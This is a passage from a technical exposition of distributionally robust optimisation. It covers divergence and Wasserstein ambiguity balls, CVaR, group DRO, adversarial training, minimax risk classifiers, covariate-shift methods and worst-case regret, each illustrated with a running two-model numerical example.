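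The inequality covers all models at once, which matters when someone chooses among them. Suppose 100 models all have a true error rate of 20%, and someone tests each on its own sample of 100 cases. The lowest observed error rate will be around 10%, so whoever picks that model will expect half the errors it will actually make. Selection can't invalidate the DRO bound in this way, because the bound already holds for whichever model is chosen. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the argument therefore doesn't depend on how rich the class of models is.

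Even when the target $Q$ is in the ball, the guarantee bounds the loss but not the regret, so another model might do much better on $Q$. Wang and Wang also describe how difficult it is to choose the radius. If it is too small, the ball may miss the true distribution and the bound may fail, and if it is too large, the bound may be far above the true loss. How serious either problem is depends on which distributions count as near.

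### Balls that reweight the training examples

One way to measure distance is to compare probabilities case by case. Let $q_i$ be the weight that a distribution $Q$ puts on training example $i$, instead of the original $1/n$. A $\phi$-divergence charges for each change of weight:

$$D_\phi(Q,\hat P_n)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(nq_i),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. The choice $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $(s-1)^2$ gives Pearson's $\chi^2$ divergence, and $\tfrac12|s-1|$ gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

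A Kullback–Leibler or Pearson ball contains only reweightings of the training examples, because any probability on a case outside the sample makes the divergence infinite. A total variation ball would allow a share $r$ of the probability to go to any possible case, including the worst one, so most authors restrict it to the observed examples.

The worst case over such a ball depends only on the list of training losses. It makes no difference which inputs produced them. Take ten losses, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.48. For a Pearson ball of radius $r$, the worst weighted mean is

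$$\text{mean}+\sqrt r\times\text{standard deviation},$$

as long as this doesn't require negative weights. With $r=0.384$ it is 1.92. The weight of the largest loss rises from 0.10 to 0.27, and the weight of each zero loss falls to 0.06.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if the true distribution is continuous, as with a precise blood pressure reading, a Kullback–Leibler ball around the sample never contains it. Every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the training examples, which have probability zero under any continuous distribution. The guarantee above then doesn't apply, but the ball can still give an approximately valid bound on the average loss. In the example above, the radius 0.384 is $3.84/n$ for $n=10$, and with this choice the worst weighted mean equals the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval, $1.96$ standard errors above the mean. Kuhn and colleagues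 review results by Lam and by Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong that extend this idea to the lowest achievable loss over all models, for large samples. These results concern only sampling error.

Finding the worst of all reweightings looks like a problem with $n$ unknowns, but its dual form has only two. For a fixed model with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the worst-case loss is

$$\min_{t,\ \lambda\ge0}\ \left\{t+\lambda r+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-t}{\lambda}\right)\right\},\qquad \phi^*(u)=\max_s\,\{us-\phi(s)\}.$$

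Here $\lambda$ acts as a price on divergence. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence one can solve for $t$, which leaves

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\ \left\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)\right\},$$

and the worst weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$. In the example, $\lambda=2$ corresponds to a radius of 0.52. The largest loss then has a weight of 0.49, and the weighted mean is 2.87.

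To train a model, one has to minimise this worst case over $\theta$ as well. Kuhn and colleagues report that ordinary stochastic gradient methods, which update the model on a few cases at a time, are unstable when applied directly to the dual. They describe an alternative that Namkoong and Duchi proposed in 2016, which treats training as a game between the model and the weights. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

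1. Draw training cases according to the current weights and adjust the model to reduce its loss on them.
2. Raise the weights of cases with high losses, then move the weights back into the ball if they have left it.

### Conditional value at risk

A simpler rule caps the weight of each example at $1/(\alpha n)$. The worst weighting then puts all the weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, and their average loss is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With the ten losses and $\alpha=0.2$, the cap is 0.5, so the worst weighting puts half the weight on the loss of 5 and half on the loss of 2. This gives a CVaR of 3.5, compared with a mean loss of 1.0.

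The dual form again replaces the weights with a threshold:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_t\ \left\{t+\frac1{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\ell_i-t,\,0)\right\}.$$

At $t=1$, only the losses of 2 and 5 exceed the threshold, by 1 and 4, so the expression is $1+\tfrac12(1+4)=3.5$. Thresholds of 0 and 5 both give 5.

This leads to a simple training algorithm, which draws a batch of cases, computes their losses and updates the model only on the worst fifth. But a small batch often misses the rare cases with very high losses, so the mean loss of its worst fifth underestimates the true CVaR on average. Kuhn and colleagues list several algorithms for training on divergence balls, including biased gradient methods and multilevel Monte Carlo methods, which combine batches of different sizes.

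Under subpopulation shift, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is an upper bound, apart from sampling error, on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution. This includes groups that nobody has identified, such as patients with an unrecorded condition. But the bound can be loose, because it also has to cover a group made up entirely of the model's mistakes. Suppose the losses in the running example are error rates. Model A is wrong on 13% of the training cases, so its worst tenth contains only errors and has an average loss of 1. Group 2 also makes up a tenth of the cases, so the bound of 1 applies to it, but model A's actual loss on that group is 0.40.

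For a total variation ball, the worst-case mean is a weighted average of CVaR and the maximum loss. With radius 0.2 and the ten losses, the worst distribution moves the weight of two zero losses to the loss of 5, which raises the mean from 1.0 to 2.0. The new mean is 0.8 times the average of the worst 80% of cases (1.25) plus 0.2 times the maximum (5).

### Model A or model B

In the running example, one can apply a total variation ball to the mix of groups and leave the distribution within each group alone. Group 2 makes up 10% of the training data, so the distance to a target with a share $q$ is $|q-0.10|$. Both models do worse on group 2, so the worst target in the ball has the largest possible share of it, $0.10+r$. The worst-case losses are

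$$\text{A: } 0.130+0.30\,r,\qquad \text{B: } 0.205+0.05\,r.$$

| Radius | Worst share of group 2 | Model A | Model B | DRO choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.130 | 0.205 | A |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.190 | 0.215 | A |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.220 | 0.220 | tie |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.225 | B |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.400 | 0.250 | B |

DRO switches from A to B at a radius of 0.3, where both models have a worst-case loss of 0.22. If half of the target cases come from group 2, a radius of 0.2 is too small. DRO then chooses A with a certificate of 0.190, but A's loss on the target is 0.250. A radius of 0.4 covers this target, and DRO then chooses B, which has a loss of 0.225 on it. If nothing has shifted, however, B's loss is 0.205, compared with 0.130 for A.

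The result depends on whether the ball can reweight individual cases or only groups. If the losses are again error rates and the ball can reweight individual cases, the worst distribution moves a share $r$ of the probability from cases that the model gets right to cases that it gets wrong. This raises the loss of either model by exactly $r$, so B does not overtake A at any radius. At a radius of 0.3, the worst-case losses are 0.430 for A and 0.505 for B. The ball contains the balanced target once the radius reaches 0.4, as before, but it also contains much worse targets that make B's advantage on group 2 irrelevant.

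### Balls that move the training examples

A reweighted sample still contains no new cases. If every training patient had the old scanner, no reweighting produces a patient with the new one. Wasserstein balls allow for new cases by moving the existing ones. As a formula, the Wasserstein distance from the first section is

$$d_W(Q,\hat P_n)=\min_\gamma\ \mathbb E_{(Z,Z')\sim\gamma}\,\|Z-Z'\|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for moving the probability of $\hat P_n$ to match $Q$. A radius therefore limits the average distance that a case moves. With 1,000 training cases and a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution may move every case by 0.1, or ten cases by 10 each and leave the rest alone. The modeller can also choose a different cost of movement, for instance an infinite cost for changing the outcome, so that only inputs move.

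The dual again uses a price $\lambda$, this time per unit of distance:

$$\max_{Q:\,d_W(Q,\hat P_n)\le r}R(\theta,Q)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\,\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|\big]\right\}.$$

Each training case $z_i$ moves to the place where the increase in loss, minus the cost of getting there, is greatest.

DRO can guarantee a bound on the target loss without improving on ERM's model, as the earlier example shows. Every training case there is $z=1$, the loss is $|1-\theta z|$, and ERM selects $\theta=1$. A radius of 0.5 is just large enough to include the target where every case is $z=1.5$. The model $\theta=2/3$ has a training loss of 1/3, and its loss changes by 2/3 for each unit that a case moves. Its worst-case loss is therefore $\tfrac13+0.5\times\tfrac23=\tfrac23$, which it reaches when every case moves down to 0.5. For $\theta=1$ the worst-case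 loss is only 0.5, so DRO selects the same model as ERM, even though $\theta=2/3$ would have had no loss on the target. The certificate of 0.5 is exact, but the ball includes upward and downward shifts of the same size, so DRO can't favour a model that suits only one direction.

One can compute the worst case exactly for several common losses. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that solving a finite convex optimisation problem gives the worst case if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the case. If those functions are linear and the distance adds up the absolute changes in each variable, a linear program is enough. The loss in the example qualifies because $|1-\theta z|$ is the larger of $1-\theta z$ and $\theta z-1$. Earlier methods relied on searches that could take a long time and still miss the optimum.

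Deep networks need an approximation. Kuhn and colleagues describe a method by Sinha and co-workers from 2018 that fixes the price $\lambda$ in advance and uses the squared distance as the cost. Each training step has two parts:

1. Starting from a training case $z_i$, move $z$ in small steps that increase $\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^2$.
2. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the moved case.

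If the loss rises at a constant rate of 2 per unit near a case and $\lambda=5$, the case moves by $2/(2\times5)=0.2$. If the rate is 0.5, it moves by 0.05. When $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalized loss has a single peak, so small steps will find it. But a large $\lambda$ means a small radius, so the method can guarantee an accurate solution only for modest shifts.

The loss and the distance also have to suit each other. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which all the data are at 0 and the loss is $z^2$. If cases can take any value, the worst-case loss is infinite for every positive radius. With a radius of 0.01, one can move a share of 0.0001 of the probability to 100, which gives an expected loss of 1, or a share of 0.00001 to 1,000, which gives 10. Moving ever smaller shares farther away raises the loss without limit. Measuring movement by squared distance avoids this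 problem. Losses that jump cause a different problem. If the loss is 0 at the training case and 1 everywhere else, even a tiny movement raises it to 1, so the worst-case loss stays at 1 as the radius shrinks towards zero. Error rates have such jumps at the boundary between two predicted classes.

### One radius for sampling error and another for shift

The radius can be chosen to cover sampling error or distribution shift. To cover sampling error, the ball only has to contain the training distribution $P$, so the radius can shrink as $n$ grows. To cover distribution shift, the radius has to stay at least as large as the shift, however large $n$ is.

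With the Wasserstein distance one can simply add the two. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so

$$d_W(\hat P_n,Q)\;\le\;d_W(\hat P_n,P)+d_W(P,Q).$$

If the sampling error is at most $\varepsilon_n$ for 95% of samples and the shift is at most $\rho$, then a radius of $\varepsilon_n+\rho$ gives a certificate with at least 95% reliability on the target. We can get $\varepsilon_n$ from probability theory, but $\rho$ is an assumption that we can't check with training data alone.

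A fixed radius also keeps its effect as the training set grows. In the running example, a radius of 0.4 on the group mix leads to model B whether there are 1,000 training cases or a million. With the Dirichlet process, by contrast, the data eventually outweighed the prior guess of a balanced population.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, the effect of a shrinking radius depends on how fast it shrinks. If the radius shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, DRO behaves like ERM in large samples. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, its effect is about as large as the sampling error and resembles a regularisation penalty. If it shrinks more slowly, the shape of the ball affects the result more than the sampling error does.

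Theory for a fixed radius and a particular target is newer. The bound on the excess loss of ERM in the first section contained the term $L\,d_W(P,Q)$, where $L$ is the largest change in loss per unit of movement. Li and colleagues prove a bound for DRO in which the distance runs from the target to the nearest distribution in a ball around $P$. That distance is $\max\{0,\,d_W(P,Q)-r\}$, so the term becomes

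$$L\max\{0,\;d_W(P,Q)-r\}.$$

A second term, a penalty for robustness, grows with $r$. If $L=2$ and the shift is 0.5, a radius of 0.2 lowers the first term from 1.0 to 0.6, and a radius of 0.5 removes it. The penalty determines whether the target loss also falls. In the example where every training case is at 1, a radius of 0.5 removes the first term, but DRO still selects the ERM model with its loss of 0.5, so the penalty cancels the whole gain.

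### Rates in high dimension

How fast can the radius for sampling error shrink? Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a radius from a theorem by Fournier and Guillin. Suppose that each case consists of $d$ numbers, with $d\neq2$, and that extreme values are very rare. For large enough $n$, the Wasserstein ball contains the training distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$ if its radius is

$$\varepsilon_n=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(2,d)},$$

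where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that don't depend on $n$. So the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$. The table leaves out the constants.

| Numbers per case | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ | Increase in $n$ that halves the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
| 48 | 0.87 | 0.75 | about 280 trillion times |

The last row corresponds to the 48 clinical measurements in the sepsis study. A thousand times as many patients would reduce the radius by only 13%. This rate is essentially the best possible for a ball that must contain $P$, so a better proof can't remove the problem. Turning the sample into a continuous distribution requires spreading the probability from $n$ points over the whole space, and in high dimension most of the space is far from all of them.

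Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the formula directly to set the radius, because its constants make the ball larger than necessary, the certificate can hold even when the ball doesn't contain $P$, and the formula doesn't use the information about $P$ in the data. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out training data, or by the bootstrap, which resamples the data. Both methods measure performance on the training distribution, so they can't show how large a radius a future shift requires.

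Later theory explains why smaller balls work. In 2019 Blanchet, Kang and Murthy weakened the requirement that the ball contain $P$. As Li and colleagues describe it, the ball only has to contain some distribution with the same best model as $P$. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean with squared loss, so the best model is the mean. If the sample mean is too low by 0.03, moving every training case up by 0.03 produces a distribution with the correct mean at a distance of 0.03. That distribution may be very different from $P$ in other respects. With 48 independent measurements per case, each with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error of the sample mean is $\sqrt{48/n}$, or about 0.007 for a million cases. The number of dimensions still matters, but it no longer appears in the exponent. This approach gives confidence regions that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, although the theory guarantees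 their coverage only in the limit of large samples.

Gao's 2023 result holds for finite samples. According to Kuhn and colleagues, it starts from a bound for one model at a time. A single model reduces each case to one number, its loss, and the average of $n$ losses has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ however many measurements each case contains. A second step extends the bound to all models at once, using a measure of how varied their losses can be. The resulting rate is again close to $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound, unlike the simple guarantee, now depends on the richness of the model class.

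Kuhn and colleagues still describe the statistical properties of DRO as "underexplored". Their survey covers the case without shift in detail but leaves out guarantees for a target distribution that differs from the training distribution.

### Matching the distance to the shift

The case for DRO under shift therefore depends on the chosen distance suiting the shift and the radius being large enough. The second condition is hard to satisfy because the size of a shift can vary enormously with the distance used to measure it.

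Suppose a new laboratory instrument reads 0.1 units higher than the old one for every patient, and none of the new readings matches an old one. Between the old and new distributions of readings, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around the old distribution contains the new one, but no reweighting of the old data reproduces it.

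The opposite can be true when the mix of groups changes. Suppose the measurements of groups 1 and 2 are 10 units apart. Raising the share of group 2 from 10% to 50% shifts the distribution by a total variation distance of 0.4, but it requires moving 40% of the cases by 10 units, which is a Wasserstein distance of 4. A Wasserstein ball of that radius also includes distributions in which every patient's measurements have moved by 4 units. If such changes never happen, a model trained to handle them may lose accuracy without any benefit.

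Y|X shift needs similar care. Reweighting can make a rare outcome common among patients with certain test results, but only if the training data include patients with both. A Wasserstein ball can add the missing combinations by moving inputs or, if the distance function allows it, by changing outcomes. If outcomes can change, the modeller has to decide how large a difference in blood pressure is equivalent to a change from healthy to septic.

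## The min-max case: prepare for the worst of a set fixed in advance

A ball around the training data contains every distribution within the radius, including many that nobody expects to meet. Sometimes the modeller knows more than how far the data may shift. For example, a hospital may know that its patients will be some mixture of groups 1 and 2, or that a new camera can change each pixel only slightly. Min-max methods over a fixed set use this knowledge to limit which cases are considered.

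### A game against nature

Wald described statistical decisions as a game in which the statistician chooses a decision rule, nature chooses the true state of the world, and the statistician incurs the resulting loss. A statistician who can't predict the true state can limit the expected loss by choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This doesn't require assuming that the state is actually chosen to cause harm.

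In the running example, where nature chooses group 1 or 2, the min-max rule selects model B. Group 2 is the worst case for B, and B is the best model for group 2, so neither the learner nor nature could do better by changing only their own choice. The minimax theorem gives general conditions under which such a pair of choices exists.

Wald's rule makes no use of probabilities, even if something is known about them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, allow for partial knowledge. With a set $\mathcal C$ of priors, and losses in place of utilities, their worst-case rule is

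$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\pi\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_{Q\sim\pi}\,R(\theta,Q).$$

This objective reduces to the Bayesian objective if $\mathcal C$ contains one prior and to Wald's rule if it contains every prior. Suppose experts disagree about the expected share of group 2 in the target. This objective selects model A if their estimates range from 10% to 30%, and model B if they range from 10% to 50%. DRO made the same choices when the worst share was 30% and 50%, respectively.

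Like the standard argument for maximising expected utility, the argument for this rule starts from axioms about preferences. One axiom of the standard argument is that anyone who prefers option $f$ to option $g$ also prefers a coin toss between $f$ and any third option $h$ to a coin toss between $g$ and $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if $h$ has the same result in every state of the world, because mixing with an option whose result varies can work as insurance. In Ellsberg's experiment, a bet on red from the unknown urn has an unknown chance of winning, and so does a bet on blue. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability one half, whatever the urn contains. Another of their axioms is that a person who is indifferent between two options considers a mixture of them at least as good as either one.

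Together with ordinary conditions such as transitivity, these axioms imply that the person judges each option by the worst prior for it in some convex set, and that their preferences determine that set uniquely. So a worst-case rule can be derived from axioms about preferences, just as a Bayesian one can. But the theorem doesn't help a modeller decide which priors belong in the set.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper in the same line, calls it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the other's lowest. With estimates from 10% to 50%, choosing either A or B over the other is not objectively rational, since A is better at 10% and B is better at 50%. The reason to choose B is therefore caution, and someone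 who accepts the same set of priors could reasonably choose A.

### The worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applies worst-case training to groups that the modeller defines. One of its tasks is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well on average by relying on the background. There are four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so misclassifying those images adds little to the average loss that ERM minimises.

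If $P_1,\dots,P_m$ are the distributions of the $m$ groups, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g=1,\dots,m} R(\theta,P_g).$$

Sagawa and colleagues call the method group DRO, although its set of distributions is not a ball around the sample. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest group loss. Minimising the largest group loss therefore gives a bound that holds for every mixture, even if the mixture that will occur is unknown.

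They prefer groups to a ball because a large ball can lead to overly pessimistic models. The groups allow very large shifts, but only in a few directions. In the running example, a ball that could reweight individual cases never led to model B, because its worst distribution put more weight on the cases each model got wrong. A mixture of the two groups can't single out those cases.

Training starts with equal weights $q_g$ on the groups and repeats three steps:

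1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose $\eta=1$ and the model has a loss of 0.10 on every example from group 1 and 0.40 on every example from group 2. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.43 and 0.57. After ten updates for each, they would be 0.05 and 0.95 if the model did not change. In practice, the weight on group 2 rises more slowly because the model improves on that group as its weight increases.

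An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that if the group weights change gradually and the losses are convex, the expected gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, so quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time.

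The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for new cases. Its guarantee covers mixtures of the groups in the training data. It doesn't cover a new group or a change within a group, for instance if the waterbirds on land are mostly gulls in training and mostly herons in the target.

Sampling error also matters more for the worst group's loss than for an average over all the data, because the worst group may be tiny. Sagawa and colleagues address this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.04 for a group of 3,000 images, so training gives more weight to the small group. How well group DRO works in large networks, which can fit every training example, is an empirical question.

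### The worst small change to an input

In other problems the danger is a small change to each input. Image classifiers, for instance, can fail after changes that people can't see. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and predicts "cat" if the total is positive. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by $1{,}000\times0.01\times0.1=1$. If an image's total was 0.8, it falls to −0.2 and the classifier no longer predicts "cat", although no single pixel has changed much.

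Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, train networks to withstand the worst change of this kind. Their objective, which they trace back to Wald, is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \ell(\theta,(X+\delta,Y))\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed changes, such as those that alter each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The maximum is inside the expectation, so an imagined attacker sees each image and picks a separate change for it. The set $\mathcal S$ limits the change to every image, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only how far images move on average.

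A training step for one image goes as follows:

1. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Bring back any pixel that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, and repeat both moves several times.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the changed image, keeping the original label.

The modeller has to know which changes don't change the right answer. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, an allowed change might turn one digit into another, and training would teach the model the wrong label. If the set contains only small pixel changes, the objective does not protect against a rotated image or a different mix of patients.

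If the worst-case loss is close to zero, then by definition almost no allowed change will fool the model on cases from the training distribution. But that loss is hard to compute for a deep network. The search in the first two steps may miss the worst change, so it gives only a lower bound on the loss, and a guarantee would need an upper bound.

Mądry and colleagues restarted the search for the worst change from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that other gradient-based attacks won't find much worse changes, but acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

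### The worst distribution that matches measured averages

A modeller who can't name groups or perturbations may still trust some averages. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, define the set of possible distributions by

$$\mathcal U=\big\{Q:\ |\mathbb E_Q[\Phi(X,Y)]-\tau|\le\lambda\big\}.$$

The function $\Phi$ turns each case into a list of numbers, $\tau$ contains their averages in the training data, and $\lambda$ contains a margin of error for each average. A minimax risk classifier has the lowest worst-case error rate over this set.

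Suppose a doctor wants to predict flu from fever and knows only that 20% of patients have flu, give or take 3 percentage points. Always predicting "no flu" has an error rate of at most 23%. No other rule can guarantee less, because the set includes distributions in which fever is unrelated to flu. Now suppose the doctor knows instead that 88% of patients, give or take 2 points, have either both fever and flu or neither. Predicting flu exactly when there is fever then has an error rate between 10% and 14%, and no rule can guarantee less than 14%.

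With many averages, a computer finds the classifier by solving the convex problem

$$\min_\mu\ \big\{1-\tau^\top\mu+\varphi(\mu)+\lambda^\top|\mu|\big\}.$$

The vector $\mu$ contains one coefficient for each average, and $\varphi$ is a convex function that accounts for the hardest possible input. In the second flu example, the expression is $0.5-0.36\mu$ for $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and $0.14\mu$ above 1. Its minimum is 0.14, at $\mu=1$. The last term penalises reliance on averages with wide margins, much as regularisation does. The minimum is also the upper bound on the error rate, so the bound requires no extra computation. Solving a second convex problem gives the lower bound.

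The bounds hold with 95% probability if the margins cover the true averages with that probability. The margins shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ and grow slowly with the number of averages. For 10,000 examples and two possible outcomes, one of the formulas of Mazuelas and colleagues gives a margin of 0.046 with 500 measurements between −1 and 1, and 0.051 with 5,000. By contrast, the radius of a Wasserstein ball that must contain the training distribution hardly shrinks with $n$ in high dimension.

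These margins are often much larger than the actual errors in the averages, so Mazuelas and colleagues recommend smaller ones for training. In tests on ten data sets, they used margins of 0.3 standard errors, and the bounds typically differed from the actual error rates by about 0.05. Bounds computed with such narrow margins are good estimates of the error rate, but they are no longer guaranteed to hold.

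The bounds also depend on the averages being right for the target. Suppose a new virus raises the share of people without flu who have a fever from 10% to 30%. Fever and flu are then both present or both absent in only 72% of patients, and the doctor's error rate is 28%, twice the upper bound.

Under covariate shift one can relax this assumption. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, take the distribution of the target inputs as known. The worst case may choose only how the outcome depends on the input, and its choice must reproduce the averages measured in the training data. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome, the best classifier has the form

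$$\hat p(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\ \theta\cdot f(x,y)\right),$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the densities of the input in the training and target distributions, and $f$ plays the role of $\Phi$.

The ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ controls how confident the prediction is. Suppose the score $\theta\cdot f$ is 2 points higher for sepsis than for no sepsis. The predicted probability of sepsis is 0.88 if the ratio is 1, 0.55 if it is 0.1, and 0.50 if such patients never occur in the training data. The prediction for patients like these is uncertain because the training averages would be the same whether or not they had sepsis, whereas in the Bayesian scanner example, predictions for new-scanner patients were uncertain because the prior allowed many coefficients.

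The more common remedy for covariate shift multiplies each training loss by the inverse ratio, $Q(x)/P(x)$, so a few examples with very large weights can dominate training. Liu and Ziebart avoid this problem by measuring their averages on the unweighted training data. But if there are too few averages, the worst case can satisfy them with confident predictions where target cases are rare, which leaves the model unsure about most target cases. More detailed averages reduce this effect. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) extends the approach to other losses.

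Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, point out that the robust classifier has the opposite weakness. Where $P(x)/Q(x)$ is large, it becomes overconfident. They combine the two remedies within a minimax risk classifier, with a training weight $\beta$ and a confidence factor $\alpha$:

$$\beta(x)=\min\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},\,C\right),\qquad \alpha(x)=\min\!\left(C\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\,1\right).$$

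With $C=2$, a kind of patient who is ten times as common in the target as in training gets a training weight of 2 instead of 10, and the confidence factor falls to 0.2 to compensate. A kind of patient who is ten times as rare in the target gets a training weight of 0.1 and a confidence factor of 1 instead of 10. The modeller needs to know the ratio or have target inputs to estimate the weights. All these covariate-shift methods also assume no Y|X shift.

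### The worst regret

A high loss can mean that the model is bad or that the cases are hard. In the running example, the best available loss is 0.10 on group 1 and 0.25 on group 2. Model A's loss on group 2 is 0.40, so its regret there, the excess over the best available loss, is 0.15. The table gives loss and regret for the original models and for a version of B whose loss on group 1 is 0.30 instead of 0.20.

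| | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss | Regret on group 1 | Regret on group 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model B, changed | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Of the original models, B has both the lower worst-case loss and the lower worst-case regret. If the changed version replaces B, it still has a lower worst-case loss than A (0.30 against 0.40), but A has the lower worst-case regret (0.15 against 0.20). Compared with A, the changed B has 0.20 more loss on group 1 and 0.15 less on group 2, so its average loss is lower only if group 2 makes up more than 57% of the target.

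Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which minimizing worst-case loss leads to a much worse choice. The task is to predict a number with squared loss. In one possible target the number is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. Their losses on the noisy target are 0.29 and 0.26, and both are higher than either prediction's loss on the constant target. Minimizing worst-case loss therefore means choosing 0.6, even though its loss is only 0.03 lower than that of 0.3 on the noisy target and is 0.21 higher on the constant one. Minimizing worst-case regret means choosing 0.3.

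Their method replaces $R(\theta,Q)$ in the min-max objective with the regret $R(\theta,Q)-\min_{\theta'}R(\theta',Q)$. For a finite list of possible targets, each of them a reweighting of the training distribution, the procedure is:

1. For each target, fit the best model to the reweighted training data and record its loss.
2. Put equal weights on the targets and fit one model to the weighted combination.
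3. Multiply the weight of each target by $e^{\eta\times\text{regret}}$, rescale the weights, fit a new model and repeat.

The final predictor draws at random from the models fitted in the last two steps. The update is like the one in group DRO, except that a target gains weight when the model does worse on it than necessary, rather than when the loss is high. To make the optimisation error as small as the sampling error, Agarwal and Zhang suggest about $n^2$ rounds for $n$ examples, each of which fits a complete model, so 1,000 examples would require about a million fits.

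If no case is more than $B$ times as common in any target as it is in training, the method's regret on every listed target is at most the best achievable worst-case regret plus a term of order $B/\sqrt n$. The advantage of a regret bound over a loss bound is clearest when noise levels differ. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean shared by two targets, with variance 1 in the first and 9 in the second. In large samples, the regret bound limits the squared error to about 1 on the first target and 9 on the second, while the bound for worst-case loss is 9 for both.

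Regret depends on which models are available for comparison, and this can cause trouble. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case with three models and two targets. With a small gap of 0.01 filled in, the losses are:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third model | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

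Worst-case regret selects the second model, although the third is far better on target 2 and almost as good on target 1. Worst-case loss selects the third, which Agarwal and Zhang agree is arguably the right choice. The two rules disagree because of the first model, which neither selects. Without it, the worst regret would be 0.50 for the second model and 0.01 for the third. A model that fits one target extremely well, perhaps through overfitting, can therefore change the choice between two others.

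### When one case decides everything

The standard objection to all these methods is that a single noisy or unlikely case can determine which model is chosen. If the original running example had a third group, with outcomes so noisy that model A's loss on it was 0.50 and model B's was 0.51, minimizing worst-case loss would select A. Model B's advantage of 0.15 on group 2 would no longer affect the choice.

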